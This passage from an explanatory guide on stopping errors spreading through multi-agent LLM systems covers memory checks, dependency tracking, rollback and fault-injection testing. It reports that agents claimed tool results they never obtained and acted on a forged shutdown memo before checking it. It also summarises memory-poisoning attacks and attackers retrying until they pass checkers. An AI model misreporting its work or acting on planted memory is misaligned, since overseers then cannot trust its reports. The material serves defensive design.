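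Once a program has found a conflict, it can show the details to the model. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt that names the model's disputed claim, describes the conflicting evidence and asks for a new answer. Unlike a plain retry, this gives the model new information. For the P20, though, code should first compare countries and purchase dates. If a difference in either explains the conflict, the reply can give both warranties and say when each applies. Otherwise, a person should see both statements with their origins and dates.

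### New facts, shared errors and minority evidence

A rule that requires several sources will reject some true claims because they are new. On the day the manufacturer extends the P20's warranty to three years, its product record may be the only source. Waiting for dealers to copy the figure would delay the correct answer without adding evidence. The program should accept a single source if it is authoritative. Without such a source, it can store the claim as "reported once" and check again later. This caution is justified even though some true reports will remain unconfirmed, because a planted claim like Ray's looks the same as real news that only one site has covered.

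Authoritative sources can also share an error. If the product record and the approved warranty terms both come from one faulty spreadsheet, tracing their origins will show that they count as one source, but it won't reveal the mistake. To find it, the company needs evidence produced in a different way, such as signed contracts or records of the repairs it has paid for. Even that can't rule out an error that affects every source, so customers and staff still need a way to dispute an answer.

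The hardest objection to agreement rules is that they suppress minority evidence. Nine pages may list the P20 as suitable for hot water, while one laboratory report records its seals failing at 80°C. The report could be the only first-hand evidence, yet a majority vote would discard it. A better rule would let serious first-hand evidence block a claim until a person has looked at it, even if most sources support the claim. But anyone could then block true claims by publishing a fake laboratory report, so the program must confirm that a report came from the laboratory it names before letting it block a claim.

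## Keeping errors out of memory and correcting those already stored

An agent's memory can keep a claim for months after anyone last checked it against a source. Designers therefore need a way to check statements before they enter memory and a way to correct errors that get through. Correction is much harder, because by then agents may have written summaries, emails and rules that depend on the false entry.

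### The memory record and the admission check

Suppose the lookup agent proposes to save "The P20 has a five-year warranty". The program should first turn this sentence into a record with separate fields:

| Field | Value for the proposed entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | P20, warranty length, 5 years | Code can compare it with the product database |
| Source | Lookup agent, answering a customer | Shows who produced the claim |
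| Time | March 2, 10:14 | Shows which later outputs could have used it |
| Status | Held | Stored, held, disputed or retracted |
| Checker | None yet | Names the program or person that checked the claim |
| Expiry | None yet | Sets the date of the next check |
| Derived from | Empty | Lists the entries and documents behind the claim |

The agent supplies only the claim, and the program fills in the rest, because an agent that invents a warranty could also invent "product database" as its source. A product fact should come from a document, so the empty last field here is already a warning.

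The program then makes one of three decisions:

- Store the entry if an authoritative record supports it.
- Hold it if the record is silent or unavailable. Other agents can't read held entries, and the program discards them after a deadline.
- Discard it if the record contradicts it. The program logs the rejection outside the agents' memory, so that a later checker can see that the same claim has failed before.

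The product record gives two years, so the program discards the five-year claim.

The P20's warranty doesn't belong in memory, because the database already has it and a copy could go out of date. Memory could instead hold a pointer to where agents can look up warranties, which would still work when the manufacturer extended the warranty to three years. Memory is more useful for facts that no database contains, such as a customer's remark that their pump stands outdoors. The customer is the best source for that, so the program should save their exact words along with the agent's paraphrase.

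An expiry date limits the damage from an undetected error. If agents use an entry four times a week, a 30-day expiry caps the affected outputs at about 17. But an agent that reads the entry on day 29 may repeat the claim in a new summary, which gets its own 30-day expiry. To prevent this, a summary should take the earliest expiry date among the entries it draws on, and renewal should require a new comparison with the record.

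### OWASP's memory playbook

Before information enters long-term memory, OWASP recommends scanning it for anomalies, recording its source, and having several agents and an outside source validate it. It also recommends "probabilistic truth-checking" to compare new knowledge with trusted sources. OWASP doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means a checker that returns a probability instead of a yes or no. Other measures limit what agents can read, for example by separating users' sessions and retrieving only entries relevant to the current task.

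OWASP recommends validating suspect entries again after they are stored and rechecking old ones for errors introduced over time. Designers should log access to memory, track how knowledge developed, keep earlier versions, and take snapshots so they can roll memory back to a validated state.

Most of this is sensible, but some of the checks would fail in the pump case. One compares new knowledge with "previously established facts". If the five-year note entered memory first, the correct figure of two years would look like the anomaly. OWASP also suggests flagging entries that change unusually often. That could catch the attacker in one of its scenarios, who repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free, but it would miss the lookup agent's error, which was written only once.

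OWASP also asks for "AI-generated" snapshots. An ordinary copy of the database would be safer, since a model that describes its own memory can leave things out or add new mistakes. OWASP wants a record of how knowledge developed, to help people investigate misinformation, and rollback, to let them restore the memory. The playbook's largest gap is that it has no step for correcting the emails and decisions that came from a false entry.

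### What happens when agents store their mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested different admission rules on three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified types of attack from network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks, with their answers, to use as examples. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

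The researchers compared four rules. The strictest was meant to represent a human reviewer, but they simulated it by comparing each answer with the known correct one. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed successfully:

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
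| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct answers | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two of them. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", an agent's tendency to give an answer similar to a stored one when the new task closely resembles the stored task. An agent that copies a mistake and saves the result then has two wrong examples for the next similar task.

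The size of each memory shows the minimum number of errors the language model let in. On health records, the model admitted about 1,780 answers, although the agent had answered only about 750 tasks correctly. At least 57% of the admitted answers were therefore wrong, yet the agent was almost twice as accurate as with the fixed memory. For driving, at least 24% of the admitted answers were wrong, and the agent did worse than with the fixed memory. The share of false entries alone therefore doesn't show whether a memory helps, so designers should compare their agent with one that stores nothing new.

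The last row of the table is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target, because nobody has the correct answer to every new task. For facts like the P20's warranty, though, a program can get close to that limit by looking up the record.

Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that agents rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results when used as examples. Together with selective storage, this improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything. The method can find a bad record without anyone reading it, but it depends on how the designer measures results. If the pump maker measured results by customer satisfaction, a reply promising five years would probably score well. Deleting rarely used entries could also remove an important warning about an unusual pump.

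A system can also introduce errors while storing a conversation, even if the user has said nothing false. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from long conversations between users and assistants, with about 15,000 labelled facts that a memory system should keep and 3,467 questions about them. Earlier tests mostly measured final answers, which can't show whether a system saved the wrong fact, failed to update it, or ignored a correct entry. HaluMem checks each stage separately after every session.

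Chen and colleagues found that memory systems tend to produce and accumulate errors when they extract and update facts, and that these errors carry over into the answers. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported the user. The user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. This is a small cascading hallucination, in which the assistant's mistake enters memory even though the user has just given the right name. In another example, a user says they used to dislike parrots but are now fascinated by them, and the system saves only the dislike.

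An admission check should examine the conversation and also compare each extracted entry with the words it came from. Recording who said them would also help, because a user's statement about their own friends should outrank the assistant's recollection.

An agent can infer bad rules even from a memory that contains no false facts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent infers a rule from past work, follows it, and then infers new rules from the results. A faulty rule can lead to others that remain after someone deletes the original. They propose storing only what the agent did and what happened, and working out fresh guidance for each task. On several benchmarks and with several models, this design had the highest overall success rate on new tasks and the lowest average cost in model calls of the designs they compared. It still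 depends on accurate records of the outcomes. If the log records only that a customer was happy with a five-year warranty, the agent may work out the same bad advice every time.

### Why deleting the entry isn't enough

Suppose the manufacturer had no admission check, and the five-year note entered shared memory on March 2. By March 16, agents have used it to write three summaries, eight customer emails and one pricing rule, which adds $40 to the price of every P20 to pay for the longer warranty.

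| Derived items | Direct source | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries A and B, emails 1–3 | The false note | New summaries, corrections to three customers |
| Summary C, emails 4–6 | Summary A | A new summary, corrections to three customers |
| Pricing rule, emails 7 and 8 | Summary C | A recalculated price, corrections to two customers |

Deleting the note leaves all twelve items in place. The reply agent can still read "five years" in the summaries, and customers still pay the extra $40. Looking only for items that came directly from the note would find five of the twelve. A text search for "five-year warranty" would miss the pricing rule, which mentions only an amount, and any email that says "covered until 2031".

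A full correction has seven steps:

1. Receive a signal. A repair clerk reports that a customer expects a free repair in year four.
2. Confirm the error. The program compares the note with the product record, and a person makes sure that the record is current. In the meantime, the program marks the note as disputed so that agents stop using it.
3. Find the entry, along with any duplicates that make the same claim in other words.
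4. Find everything derived from it. The program looks for items that list the note as a source, then for items that list those items, and continues until it finds nothing new.
5. Retract or recompute each item. The order matters, because a new summary C will repeat the error if the program writes it before correcting summary A.
6. Notify the agents that used the entry. An agent in the middle of a conversation may already have the note in its input, where a change to memory won't reach it. Restarting the conversation is usually safer than adding a correction.
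7. Test that the error doesn't return. The program asks each agent about the P20's warranty in several different ways, both immediately and a week later, when any scheduled summaries will have run again.

In step 5, the program should mark the note as retracted and hide it from the agents, but not erase it. The admission check can then recognise the same claim if an agent proposes it again.

### Recording what depends on what

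Programs that track such dependencies are much older than language models. Jon Doyle described one in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). It stores one or more justifications for each belief. A justification lists beliefs that the system must hold, and sometimes beliefs that it must not hold. The system keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is valid. When it withdraws a belief, it re-examines every belief that relied on the withdrawn one.

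Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a different approach, which labels each conclusion with every set of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Let N be the note that gives the P20's warranty as five years, and R the record that gives it as two:

| Conclusion | Sufficient assumptions | After rejecting N |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in year one are free | {N} or {R} | {R}, so it stands |
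| Repairs in year four are free | {N} | None, so it falls |

Deleting everything that came from the note would also have removed the true statement about year one. The system records that N and R contradict each other and rejects any conclusion that depends on both. Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time, whereas de Kleer's can work with several. While the manufacturer investigates the conflict, a system like de Kleer's could list which replies would change under each warranty.

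Both methods require the program to record each inference as it makes it. A language model that writes a paragraph from 20 notes leaves no such record, and nobody can tell from the text which notes influenced which sentence. The surrounding program can log all 20 notes as possible sources, but this flags too much. Suppose a memory has 200 notes and 30 summaries, each based on 20 randomly chosen notes. Retracting one note would flag three summaries on average. If three are flagged and each email draws on three random summaries, about 28% of emails will draw on at least one flagged summary, although very few mention the P20.

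The program can then search the flagged texts for claims about the P20's warranty, which is much less work than searching everything the agents have written. Asking the model which notes it used would give a shorter list, but the model might leave out the relevant one. It is better to write summaries as lists of separate claims, each with its own sources, and turn them into prose only when someone needs to read them.

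Many current agents don't keep their memory in this form. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes how the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw use plain-text files instead. People can easily read and edit these files, and version control can show when a line appeared, but not which later notes or code relied on it.

### Where corrections come from

The best way to detect a stored error is usually to compare the memory with an authoritative record. The pump maker could compare every stored product fact with the database each night, which would catch the five-year note within a day. The comparison also supplies the correct value, but only for facts the database covers.

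A failed test can reveal errors that no record covers, such as a wrong instruction for connecting two systems. But it shows only that something is wrong, so if the agent used 15 memory entries to write the code, somebody still has to find the false one.

Complaints from users can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, but people rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. A customer who believes a two-year warranty lasts five years has no reason to object until the pump breaks in year three. All eight emails could therefore go unchallenged for two years, while a reply that wrongly promised only one year might bring a complaint the same afternoon.

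A model's critique of its own output is the easiest signal to get but the least reliable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported better results, but they decided when the model should stop revising by using the correct answers, which a real agent doesn't have.

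More recent results are mixed. Most models in the 2026 Arizona study could correct their own mistakes in a new conversation, but those mistakes concerned simple facts the models had already learned. More worryingly, in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, a language model checking answers without access to the correct ones let hundreds of wrong answers into memory. Self-critique therefore seems most useful for correcting errors in reasoning and general knowledge, not company facts like the P20's warranty.

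### False corrections

Anyone who can correct an agent may also be able to mislead it. An attacker doesn't always need direct access to the memory. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to make an agent store malicious reasoning that resembles its normal notes. Another attack, MemoryGraft, plants records of supposedly successful tasks for the agent to imitate. It exploits the same copying that Xiong and colleagues found with accidental errors.

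*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested 16 attacks, delivered in emails or calendar invitations, on agents that had no active defence and a normal week's work in memory. On average, the agents stored the attacker's text in 98% of cases and acted on it in 60%. The least vulnerable agent, ExpeL, acted on it in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the language model.

*MemSecBench* (2026) reports similar results from 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Malicious entries persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the full attack, from storage to harmful action, succeeded in 50.3%, so about 60% of the stored entries led to the action. Both studies tested planted attacks, so their rates don't apply to accidental errors, but the memory systems stored most of what reached them.

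Attackers can also edit memory files directly. *Bad Memory* cites a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory files. The changes persisted across projects, sessions and reboots. An admission check inside the agent wouldn't have detected them, so the system also needs to control which programs can write to those files.

A user's message should be able to start a correction but not supply the new value. If a customer writes, "Your colleague told me the warranty is actually five years", the program should look up the warranty record and, if it lists two years, leave memory unchanged. The exception is information about the users themselves. A customer can correct their own address once the system has confirmed who they are, but not another customer's address or a product fact.

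### The eight simulated worlds

The American company Emergence AI tested how agents with lasting memories respond to attacks and false information. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that the company started eight simulated towns on June 29, each with ten agents and more than 120 tools. Seven of the towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mixture. Most towns ran for 16 days, but according to Inc. Russia, the Grok 4.3 town ended on the fourth day because its agents ran out of energy.

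On day four, the researchers began sending messages that linked to a malicious page. A later wave put the harmful code in the message itself. Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven towns that faced this attack recognised the danger and warned the others. Some still opened the link, ran the code or saved it. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as "valuable technical documentation", a phrase Qubit gives in Hungarian translation. No town removed the traces afterwards.

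About 46 hours after the attack ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the malicious address again, though the page was already offline. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes the address as one the agents had remembered, but Qubit reports that the agent took it from an old message. If so, cleaning the agents' notes wouldn't have prevented the second attempt. A correction has to cover inboxes, noticeboards and logs as well as anything the designers call memory. It also has to be tested later, since a check an hour after the attack would have found nothing wrong.

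The researchers also tested how agents handled false information. On day ten, a forged memo claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut down advanced AI systems, including the towns. In every remaining town, agents acted before checking the claim. An agent in the DeepSeek town published a rebuttal after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days the town's agents treated the threat as real in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the rebuttal. Writing a correction evidently didn't remove the false belief even from its author's later work. A program that marked the memo "retracted" and withheld it from the agents might have worked better, although the experiment didn't test this.

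Emergence ran each town only once and designed the experiment to expose weaknesses, so these events show what can happen but not how often. It mainly recommends building protections into the surrounding system instead of relying on the agents' judgment. Qubit points out that Emergence sells services based on this approach, but the recommendation fits the results, since the agents recognised the malicious messages and some stored the code anyway.

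### Retraction or rollback

Retraction removes a false entry and whatever depended on it. Rollback restores the whole memory from a snapshot taken before the error. Suppose the pump maker's agents add 40 entries a day. In the 14 days before anyone notices the mistake, they add 560, including the false note, the three summaries and the pricing rule. Rolling back to March 1 removes these five bad entries but also the other 555, which may include customers' addresses and requests.

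Retraction keeps those 555 entries, but it works only if the program finds everything that depended on the note. If the program has an independent 95% chance of finding each of the three summaries and the pricing rule, it has a 19% chance of missing at least one, which can then spread the error again. Retraction is therefore better when provenance is good and the error is well understood, while rollback is better when an attacker may have changed an unknown number of entries.

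Rollback works only if the company knows when the error entered memory and still has a snapshot from before that date. If it keeps snapshots for only a week, it will have no clean copy by March 16. Restoring an old snapshot may also bring back other errors. If staff corrected a wrong delivery time on March 9, the March 1 snapshot will still contain the wrong time. The program must therefore reapply all later corrections before the agents restart.

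A company can combine the two methods. The program restores the snapshot, then readmits any of the 560 later entries that don't depend on the note and that pass the admission check. This takes longer, but it recovers most of the lost information and gives the company a second chance to catch other mistakes. *MemSecBench* found that memory systems differ in how well they selectively remove malicious entries, so a company should practise the procedure on its own system before it needs it.

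Neither method can undo what has already left the system. The eight customers still have their emails, and honouring the promises could cost $2,400, at $300 per customer. The company needs to write to each of them, saying clearly which sentence was wrong and what it will do about the promise. It also owes a $40 refund to anyone who paid the higher price. Provenance records show whom to contact.

Training causes a similar problem. If the company has trained a new model on the March emails, the model may have learned that the P20 has a five-year warranty, and restoring the agents' memory won't change that. Removing one fact from a trained model is difficult because the fact isn't stored in a single known place, as it would be in a database. The safest remedy is to go back to the earlier model and train it again without the eight emails, which the company can do only if it kept that model and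 a list of the training examples.

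## Testing the safeguards together

Every safeguard lets some errors through and blocks some true claims. A company that uses several has to test them together because they often miss the same errors, so it can't predict their combined effect from the accuracy of each one.

### Choosing checks and putting them in order

The right checks depend on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and how many resources checking takes.

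| | Product description | Binding quote | Medical recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Misleads a buyer | Commits the company to free repairs | Could injure a patient |
| Chance of undoing it | Good, because staff can edit the page | Good until the customer receives it, poor afterwards | Often none once treatment starts |
| Checks before use | Format, product record | Format, product record, and a person for large orders | Format, patient's record, current guideline, and always a clinician |
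| If evidence is missing | Leave the detail out | Hold the quote | Give no recommendation and alert a clinician |
| Harm from blocking a true claim | A less useful page | A delayed sale | Possibly a delayed treatment |

The last row is easy to overlook, but withholding correct advice can harm a patient, so a stricter check in medicine isn't automatically safer.

If a claim has to pass every check and no check changes it, the order of the checks affects only how much time and money they take. The checks that take the least time and money should therefore go first. In the earlier example, a person would need about 67 hours to read all 1,000 claims, compared with nine for the flagged ones.

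The order of checks matters more when agents rewrite claims between them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed financial reports. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but 50.9% in the fourth's. By then, a wrong cost might have become a growth rate or a remark about rising expenses. This supports checking a figure before another agent calculates with it, as with the warranty's expiry date.

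### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, a check passed 865 of 1,000 claims, including 10 false ones. Suppose a second check also catches 80% of false claims in general and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. It catches only 40% of the 10 remaining false claims, because the first check has already removed the easier ones. Six false claims therefore get through both checks, rather than the two that would if the second check still caught 80%. The second check also holds about 86 more true claims, bringing the total number of true claims held to 181.

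The conditional miss rate measures this overlap:

conditional miss rate = false claims that both checks miss / false claims that the first check misses

Here the rate is 60% (6/10), although the second check misses only 20% of false claims overall. Errors with a common cause raise this rate, as do claims that are hard for any checker.

As with a panel of models, the company can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same labelled false claims. Singh and Pawar published such counts for several models that looked for the planted figures in the first agent's output. These are the results for two of them:

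| | Qwen3.5-397B caught it | Qwen3.5-397B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash caught it | 236 | 15 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it | 65 | 30 | 95 |
| Total | 301 | 45 | 346 |

Qwen missed 13.0% of all the errors but 31.6% of those that Gemini missed. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 12 of the same errors instead of 30. Neither model had the source documents, so both had to judge figures by whether they looked plausible.

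The estimate needs many first-check misses to be precise. If the first check misses ten errors and the second check misses six of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. A first check that misses 20% of errors would need about 500 false claims to produce 100 misses.

The company can then work out whether the second check is worth its cost:

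benefit = false claims caught × harm from each × (1 − chance of undoing it in time)

Suppose all the claims are for binding quotes, each error costs $300, and nobody can undo it. Catching four errors saves $1,200. Running the check costs $8.65 at one cent per claim, and reviewing the 90 claims it flags costs $180 at $2 each, so the check is worthwhile. For product descriptions, where each error might cost $10 and staff might correct half the errors in time, the same check would save only $20.

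### Planting errors

Engineers often test safeguards by planting faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes it as a standard way to evaluate dependable systems, since many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

The pump maker could run such a test as follows:

1. Make a copy of the system that can't email customers or issue real quotes.
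2. Prepare false claims with known correct answers, along with true claims for comparison. Some of the true ones should be surprising, such as a pump that really does have a five-year warranty.
3. Insert the false claims at each point where an error could enter: a model's draft, a tool request, a tool result, a retrieved page, a message between agents and the shared memory.
4. Run every case with all the safeguards, with each one removed in turn, and with none. Restore the same memory before each run, so that only the safeguards differ.
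5. Use code to follow each claim and whatever agents derive from it.

The company's main measures should be the share of false claims that reach another agent, the share that reach memory, and the share that lead to an action. It should also record how long it takes to correct an error everywhere, the share of true claims the safeguards block, and the delay and cost they add.

With invented results for 300 false and 300 true claims, a test of two safeguards might look like this:

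| Safeguards running | False claims in memory | False claims in an action | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission check and record check before action | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Admission check only | 12 | 9 | 22 |
| Record check before action only | 300 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 300 | 210 | 0 |

Removing either safeguard alone adds only six or seven false actions, but removing both adds 207. Removing one safeguard at a time can therefore understate the value of safeguards that back each other up. The table also shows why counting false actions alone is a poor measure, because without the admission check, all 300 false claims stay in memory for later tasks.

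Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used pairs of matched runs to measure the effect of one planted error. In one run of each pair, Gurram changed an argument in the agent's first tool request, for example from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 47 pairs, only the run without the planted error failed, so a single pair is weak evidence of the error's effect.

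The measured increase depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram's main results came from code that compared each run with the correct tool calls and values, and they showed an increase of 22.0 percentage points. When three language models judged the same answers by majority vote, the increase was 2.5 points. The judges' reference texts described the tasks without giving the correct values. Judges can also flag too many runs, so *AgentCheck* (2026), which plants faults in tool responses, treats its judge's estimate of how often errors spread as an upper bound.

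A test must also confirm that the planted error arrived. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed unaffected in Gurram's experiment, but in 165 of its 175 runs with a planned error, it never executed a tool call, so the program usually had nothing to change. Its answers were wrong about 95% of the time with or without the planted error.

### How many trials are enough?

If a test shows no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For a company that issues 2,000 quotes a month, that rate would mean about 20 false quotes a month.

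When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the claim that the P20 has a five-year warranty are closer to one trial than to 300. Each entry point also needs enough trials of its own, because a test of false tool results doesn't establish how well the system handles false memories. If the company changes a safeguard after a failure, it should use new claims for the next test, because passing with the old ones would show only that it has fixed the errors it knew about.

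### Evaluations of combined safeguards

Some of the evidence comes from repeating one check. Singh and Pawar ran code after each of the first three agents in their chain to compare numbers with reference values and pass corrections to the next agent. This left 16.2% of the planted errors in the final reports, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with a check only at the end.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, their end check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have lowered the number that survived. A fairer comparison would let the end check block the report or send it back. The drop in GPT-4o's detection rate from the first agent to the fourth is better evidence for checking early.

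Their results also show that a repeated check can add little. The first check caught 261 of the 346 errors, and all three together caught 266. The two later checks missed 80 of the 85 errors that the first one missed, a conditional miss rate of 94%. If the checks missed errors independently, their separate miss rates would multiply to 10.6%, but 23.1% of errors escaped all three. All three used the same matching rule, so if one misread a number because of its format, the others could too.

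Only one of the repeated checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm. But in 87 cases, the next agent dropped the wrong number without using the right one. The reports were rated 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency with the repeated checks and 4.44 with the end check. The repeated checks may have reduced consistency by less than this gap, because reports without any checks scored 4.16, and the end check changed nothing, so it can't have made the reports better.

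Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, combined different kinds of checks in a system called CHARM. One component compares each step with the retrieved evidence, the second looks for shifts in meaning between steps, and the third looks for unexplained rises in the model's confidence. A final rule combines their scores and can stop the agent. Mishra added the components one by one on questions from the HotpotQA dataset:

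| Components | Planted cascades detected | False alarms | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence check | 61.2% | 4.8% | 74 ms |
| Plus consistency check | 79.4% | 5.0% | 142 ms |
| Plus confidence check | 86.1% | 5.2% | 178 ms |
| Plus combining rule | 92.5% | 5.3% | 215 ms |

The gains suggest that different checks complement one another better than copies of one check do. The last row is harder to interpret. The final rule gives the three scores weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and raises an alarm at 0.55, so no single score can trigger it. In discussing these results, Mishra doesn't explain why adding this rule would catch more errors.

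Across four datasets, CHARM detected 89.4% of planted cascades. Its most effective remedy was a second model that saw only the question and the disputed claim, and checked them against a separate copy of Wikipedia. The second model resolved 95.2% of the detected cascades it handled but doubled the computation required. If it worked equally well on every detected cascade, about 15% of all planted cascades would remain uncorrected.

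Two studies of tool calls show that some errors can get past combined checks. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) compared five setups, from no defence to a full set of checks, with 400 trials for each type of error. In the hardest type, 61 of the 400 bad calls got through, all valid under the schema of the tool they named. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method that adjusts the model's internal processing. Removing its four components in turn showed that each contributed, but the method helped much less with wrong argument values than with other tool-call errors. The study also counted the new errors the method introduced, as any test of automatic correction should.

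A company can also use planted errors to decide where to put a safeguard. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors and used the results to find weak points in six kinds of agent system. Adding retrieval there raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The baseline had no retrieval, so some of the gain may have come from retrieval itself rather than the choice of agent.

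None of these evaluations tests all of OWASP's safeguards together. CHARM comes closest, because it checks claims, can stop the agent, consults a separate source and repairs errors. But the tests in the table remove only parts of the detection system. They also cover individual questions and don't measure whether a false claim stays in memory and affects later tasks. The 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues tracked memory over many tasks, but the only safeguards it combined were selective storage and deletion.

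### Better scores from saying less

A system can improve its average hallucination score by deleting true claims. Suppose a reply about the P20 contains five claims, and a scorer compares each with a list of reference facts. Three true claims score 0.1 each. The false five-year warranty scores 0.3, because its wording resembles the entry for a two-year warranty. The true claim about the stainless-steel casing has no matching entry, so it scores 1, the value that one formula in the paper by Jamshidi and colleagues gives to unmatched claims. The average is:

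(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1) / 5 = 0.32

If an agent deletes the claim about the casing, the average falls to 0.6/4, or 0.15. The score more than halves, although the agent removed a true claim and kept the false one. Deletion probably explains part of the improvement in the rewriting experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues.

Refusing whole answers has the same effect. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an agent after two tool errors, or when its answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 points came from withholding wrong answers more often than chance would.

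Those figures used a crude text-matching score. Under Gurram's stricter method, 100 of the 186 withheld answers would have been wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if answers had been withheld at random. Variation between runs may explain part of the shortfall. The number rule did particularly badly, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

A fair test should count the true claims and usable answers that remain, and compare the system with one that deletes or refuses the same amount at random.

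### Accidents and attackers

A test with randomly chosen errors can predict the rate of accidental errors if the test cases resemble real ones, but not how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker looks for the errors that get through. Suppose a checker misses 20% of false claims. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. If the attacker can then reuse the successful wording, the miss rate for that claim may be close to 100%.

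Average accuracy, agreement between models and score thresholds are therefore poor guides to how well the safeguards would work against an attacker. The 61 bad tool calls that passed every check are a minor problem if such calls are rare, but an attacker would try to produce calls of that kind.

Limits that don't depend on how a claim is worded carry over better. If the quoting program copies the warranty from a record that neither agents nor outsiders can change, a more persuasive false note makes no difference. The same goes for an account that lacks permission to delete data, and for a clean snapshot that attackers can't reach. These protections fail if someone gains access to the record, permissions or snapshots, so the company has to test those separately.

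An attacker can also exploit any weakness that random tests reveal. Measured costs and false-alarm rates apply to ordinary use, but an attacker may deliberately trigger alarms to overload reviewers. A full test should therefore include people who know how the checks work and try to defeat them. The company should report how many attempts these people made, because a lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of safety if they tried only a few times.

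### Signs of failure in operation

A system can get worse after it passes its tests, for instance when a supplier changes a model or false claims build up in memory. These signs should prompt an investigation:

- **Agreement rises while accuracy falls.** The checkers may be copying one another or reading the same false note. To notice this, the company needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't rely on the checkers, such as a weekly random sample that code or a person compares with the original records.
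- **Agents keep retrying.** If the average quote used to take 1.2 attempts and now takes three, a record may be out of date, or the agent may be guessing until something passes.
- **Reviewers approve nearly everything.** Careful reviewers would approve about 70% of the flagged claims in the earlier example, so an approval rate of 99% would suggest that they have stopped reading. The company can add a few known false claims to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve, provided that code prevents those claims from going any further.
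- **Corrected errors return.** If an agent proposes the five-year warranty again after its retraction, a summary, inbox or old snapshot probably still contains it.
- **Agents report checks that never happened.** Gurram found that agents claimed tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. One cause was that the surrounding program accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run before executing the request. Comparing each claimed lookup with the tool log would expose this.

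A drop in alarms can also be a sign of trouble. Gurram's monitor rarely stopped Gemini 2.0 Flash because the model made few tool calls, even though many of its answers were wrong. The pump maker should therefore keep planting a few harmless test errors after launch and suspend automatic quotes if the checks stop catching them.
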